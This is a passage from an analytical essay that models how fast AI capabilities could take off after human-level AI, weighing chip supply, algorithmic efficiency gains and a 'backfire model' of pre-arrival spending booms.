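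If ordinary progress has made robots and automated factories common by 2045, an industrial explosion could start much sooner after human-level AI arrives than in the running example. China might also be mass-producing EUV machines by then, so the supply of chips could increase faster when spending rises. Either change would favor a faster takeoff in the late cases, including the one with headroom of one.

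Software progress could make this comparison unimportant. Davidson expects the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after human-level AI to take a month or less. If that pace continued, efficiency would grow a thousandfold in ten months, while the world's compute would take four years to grow six- to eightfold in the running example. How much spending had already grown would then hardly affect the takeoff, except through the effect described in the backfire model. In that model, companies that had spent heavily beforehand would have less efficient software with more room for improvement, and more chips to run AI researchers on, so takeoff would be faster after a spending boom than before one.

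If research depends on new compute instead, the order in the tables still holds. In the AI Futures Model, for example, stopping compute growth in 2029 triples the time from automated coding to superintelligence. The effect of an early arrival can therefore reverse depending on how much AI researchers can do with existing chips, even if the estimates of money, chips and power stay the same.
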